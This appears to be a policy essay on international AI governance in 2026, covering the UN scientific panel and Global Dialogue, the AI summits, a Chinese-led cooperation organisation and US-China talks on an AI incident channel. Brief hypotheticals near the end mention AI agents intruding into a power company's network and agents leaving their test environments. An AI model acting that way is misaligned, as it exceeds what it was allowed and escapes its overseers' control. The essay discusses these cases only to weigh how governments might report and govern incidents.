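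The panel's report makes no policy recommendations. A health ministry in Lusaka can learn from it that control methods lag behind what AI agents can do, but not whether to license those agents. Governments without enough staff to draw their own conclusions may have to adopt those of Brussels, Washington or Beijing. However, a panel with members from 37 countries might have split if it had tried to make recommendations.

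The panel declined to make recommendations, but critics still questioned its independence. On 8 July, two days after the Geneva dialogue opened, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues published "The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence" in Tech Policy Press. This charge is narrower than an accusation of bias and puts the burden of proof on the panel.

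The doubt is understandable, because three members work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the panel has to assess, and Bengio has taken public positions on how dangerous AI is. But without anyone from industry, the panel would know less about the newest models. Publishing a record of who wrote each part, and who stepped aside and when, would address more of the criticism than staying silent on policy does.

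### All 193 governments in one hall

Every UN member state could attend the Global Dialogue in Geneva and choose its own delegates. The permanent representatives of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. In a later discussion described by Tanner and colleagues, some participants called the Dialogue the first genuine opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found it abstract and could not see where it would lead.

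The UN dialogue added more countries than any other meeting on AI, and it gave capacity-building a hearing that it would not have had among the G7. But the newcomers had no draft rule to change. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Unless it adds more, the scientific panel, which has a three-year term, will go on producing evidence after the dialogue meant to discuss it has ended.

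The AI for Good Global Commission, formed the same week, has roughly 44 members, including leaders from Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and executives of Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. It aims to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Membership gives a few African governments direct access to the people who sell chips and models. But all the executives Tanner and colleagues name come from American or Canadian companies, so China's developers are absent, as they were from the lunch in Évian.

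### China at the summits

The hosts of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park selected participants by state, and each host could decide which states to invite. China was invited in some form to all four summits.

| Summit | Signatories of the declaration | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Attended the ministers' session, did not sign | Signed |
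| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |

China was a regular participant in the summits, and in Paris it signed a text that the United States refused to sign. But it had no part in the agreement on testing models before release that a smaller group of like-minded governments reached with the leading companies on the second day at Bletchley. In Seoul, the hosts limited the leaders' session to the G7 countries and a few partners.

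The number of signatories tripled between 2023 and 2026, while the texts focused less on danger. The Bletchley Declaration referred to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Paris statement was mostly about inclusion, sustainability and access, and Britain declined to sign it partly because it did not address national security enough. One possible explanation is that the new participants changed the texts because most of them cared more about getting AI than about restraining it. But the hosts and the political mood in Washington also changed, and France wanted investment regardless of who attended.

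Of the four, the Bletchley summit is the most likely to have changed conduct in China. After Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at the summit, Chinese academics and former officials began working on a counterpart modelled on the institutes, which they had not been invited to join.

### A Chinese-led organisation

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and that autumn Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the US president did not attend. A year later 29 states signed the agreement to establish the organization, which will tentatively have its headquarters in Shanghai. China wrote the plan, though any willing government could apparently sign.

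The organisation promises to help members build their own AI capacity, which was governments' top priority in the UN's consultations and which the Western summits had not fully addressed. Tanner and colleagues report more scepticism among their participants, who noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined. Speakers called it more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also thought that Chinese help so far had come more through open models than through diplomacy. Governments can download open models such as Alibaba's Qwen without signing an agreement.

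These critics were mostly talking about an organisation that barely existed. Its budget and first projects will be better evidence than its list of signatories. So far it has brought together 29 governments, 15% of the UN's membership, and there is no sign that it has changed anyone's conduct. Its shortage of African members is awkward because it says it wants to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

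### Trade negotiators talk about AI

The dialogue between the United States and China has the fewest participants and the most power to change what laboratories do. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a statement by China's commerce ministry on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade talks. CCTV News adds that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it in New York. Biden administration officials had already met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, so the New York dialogue was the first only under the trade mechanism.

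Xi was in the United States on a state visit that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) gives the White House version, which uses a different name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and says it would meet by November.

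A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether such a bilateral arrangement, closer to the American model, meant China had changed its position. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was willing to talk to the United States at the same time, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He did not say which rules would prevail if the UN and the bilateral talks produced different ones.

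The most detailed Chinese description of the November agenda comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. The financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) republished it as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November"). Yuyuan Tantian proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. It also calls for hearing from more countries. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the commentator that there had been too little time in September for such details.

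In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would sit at each end of a telephone line between the two countries. If a swarm of American AI agents got into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether it was an accident or an attack. The line would help only if someone on duty knew what the laboratory was running.

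### Did the November talks take place?

The two leaders discussed AI on 19 November, when they met in Shenzhen around the time of another Asia-Pacific summit. It is uncertain whether the separate round of the dialogue took place. On 8 October, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning would not give a date and referred a reporter to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻. In November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News wrote that both sides had confirmed the 27th and that Bessent had talked about preparations for it on the 10th.

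No public result seems to have followed by early December. On 2 December the Chinese policy adviser Gong Ke was still asking the two countries to align their definitions of an AI accident. If the round took place, the countries either did not align their definitions or did not publish what they agreed.

One new claim came out of the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, covers a television interview in which Bessent described an understanding that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement. This would go considerably further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

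VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Xi's reported words were more general. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Neither has said, for example, whether a general could approve a hundred targets an hour on a machine's advice or would have to study each one.

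According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese summary of the meeting between Xi and Trump promised greater cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough. Meanwhile, the dispute over chips and computing power, the most contested subject, intensified. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, Washington tightened its limits on advanced chips and on renting computing power abroad. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry protested against these rules and against American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

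The dialogue can still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated about nuclear weapons while they competed over them, and a channel for discussing incidents is most useful to governments that distrust each other. But the dialogue does not yet meet the test applied to the other bodies, because it has not published a definition or procedure, and neither government is known to have changed how it handles an AI incident.

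### More bodies, and possibly more rules

By late 2026 a government that wanted to take part in AI governance could send a delegation to the UN dialogue, join the Chinese-led organisation or sign up to Pax Silica, the American initiative on supply chains. Several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise feared that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would together reinforce the idea of two camps. They also thought that countries might divide over technical standards for AI agents.

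The objection is serious because more countries could take part while fewer shared the same rules. For example, one group might require developers to report every case of an agent leaving its test environment, while the other requires reports only of cases that cause damage. A company selling in both markets could follow the stricter rule everywhere, which would do little harm, but it could also run its riskiest tests where it has less to report. The two groups' incident records would then be hard to compare, and each group could sincerely believe that the other's laboratories were the dangerous ones.

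Competition also has some merit, because a country that both groups want to recruit can bargain. In July 2026 many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance about their access to American models, after Washington had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. They might have had less chance of being heard without an alternative in Shanghai. So far the two groups deal mostly with chips, investment and training. There is a risk that they will adopt different rules for dangerous models, but they have not yet done so.

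The damage would be smaller if both groups used the same basic definitions. The UN panel could propose some without telling anyone how to act on them, since defining an incident is closer to science than to policy. One participant in the July discussion said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing players, as a conductor does. But the participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to an incident with an open-weight model.

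The incident channel could be that specific thing, but it could also make two governments' private definition the one every country uses, because few others could insist on a different one. If the two governments sent a draft definition to the UN dialogue in New York in May 2027, before settling the wording, the other 191 member states could comment on it.
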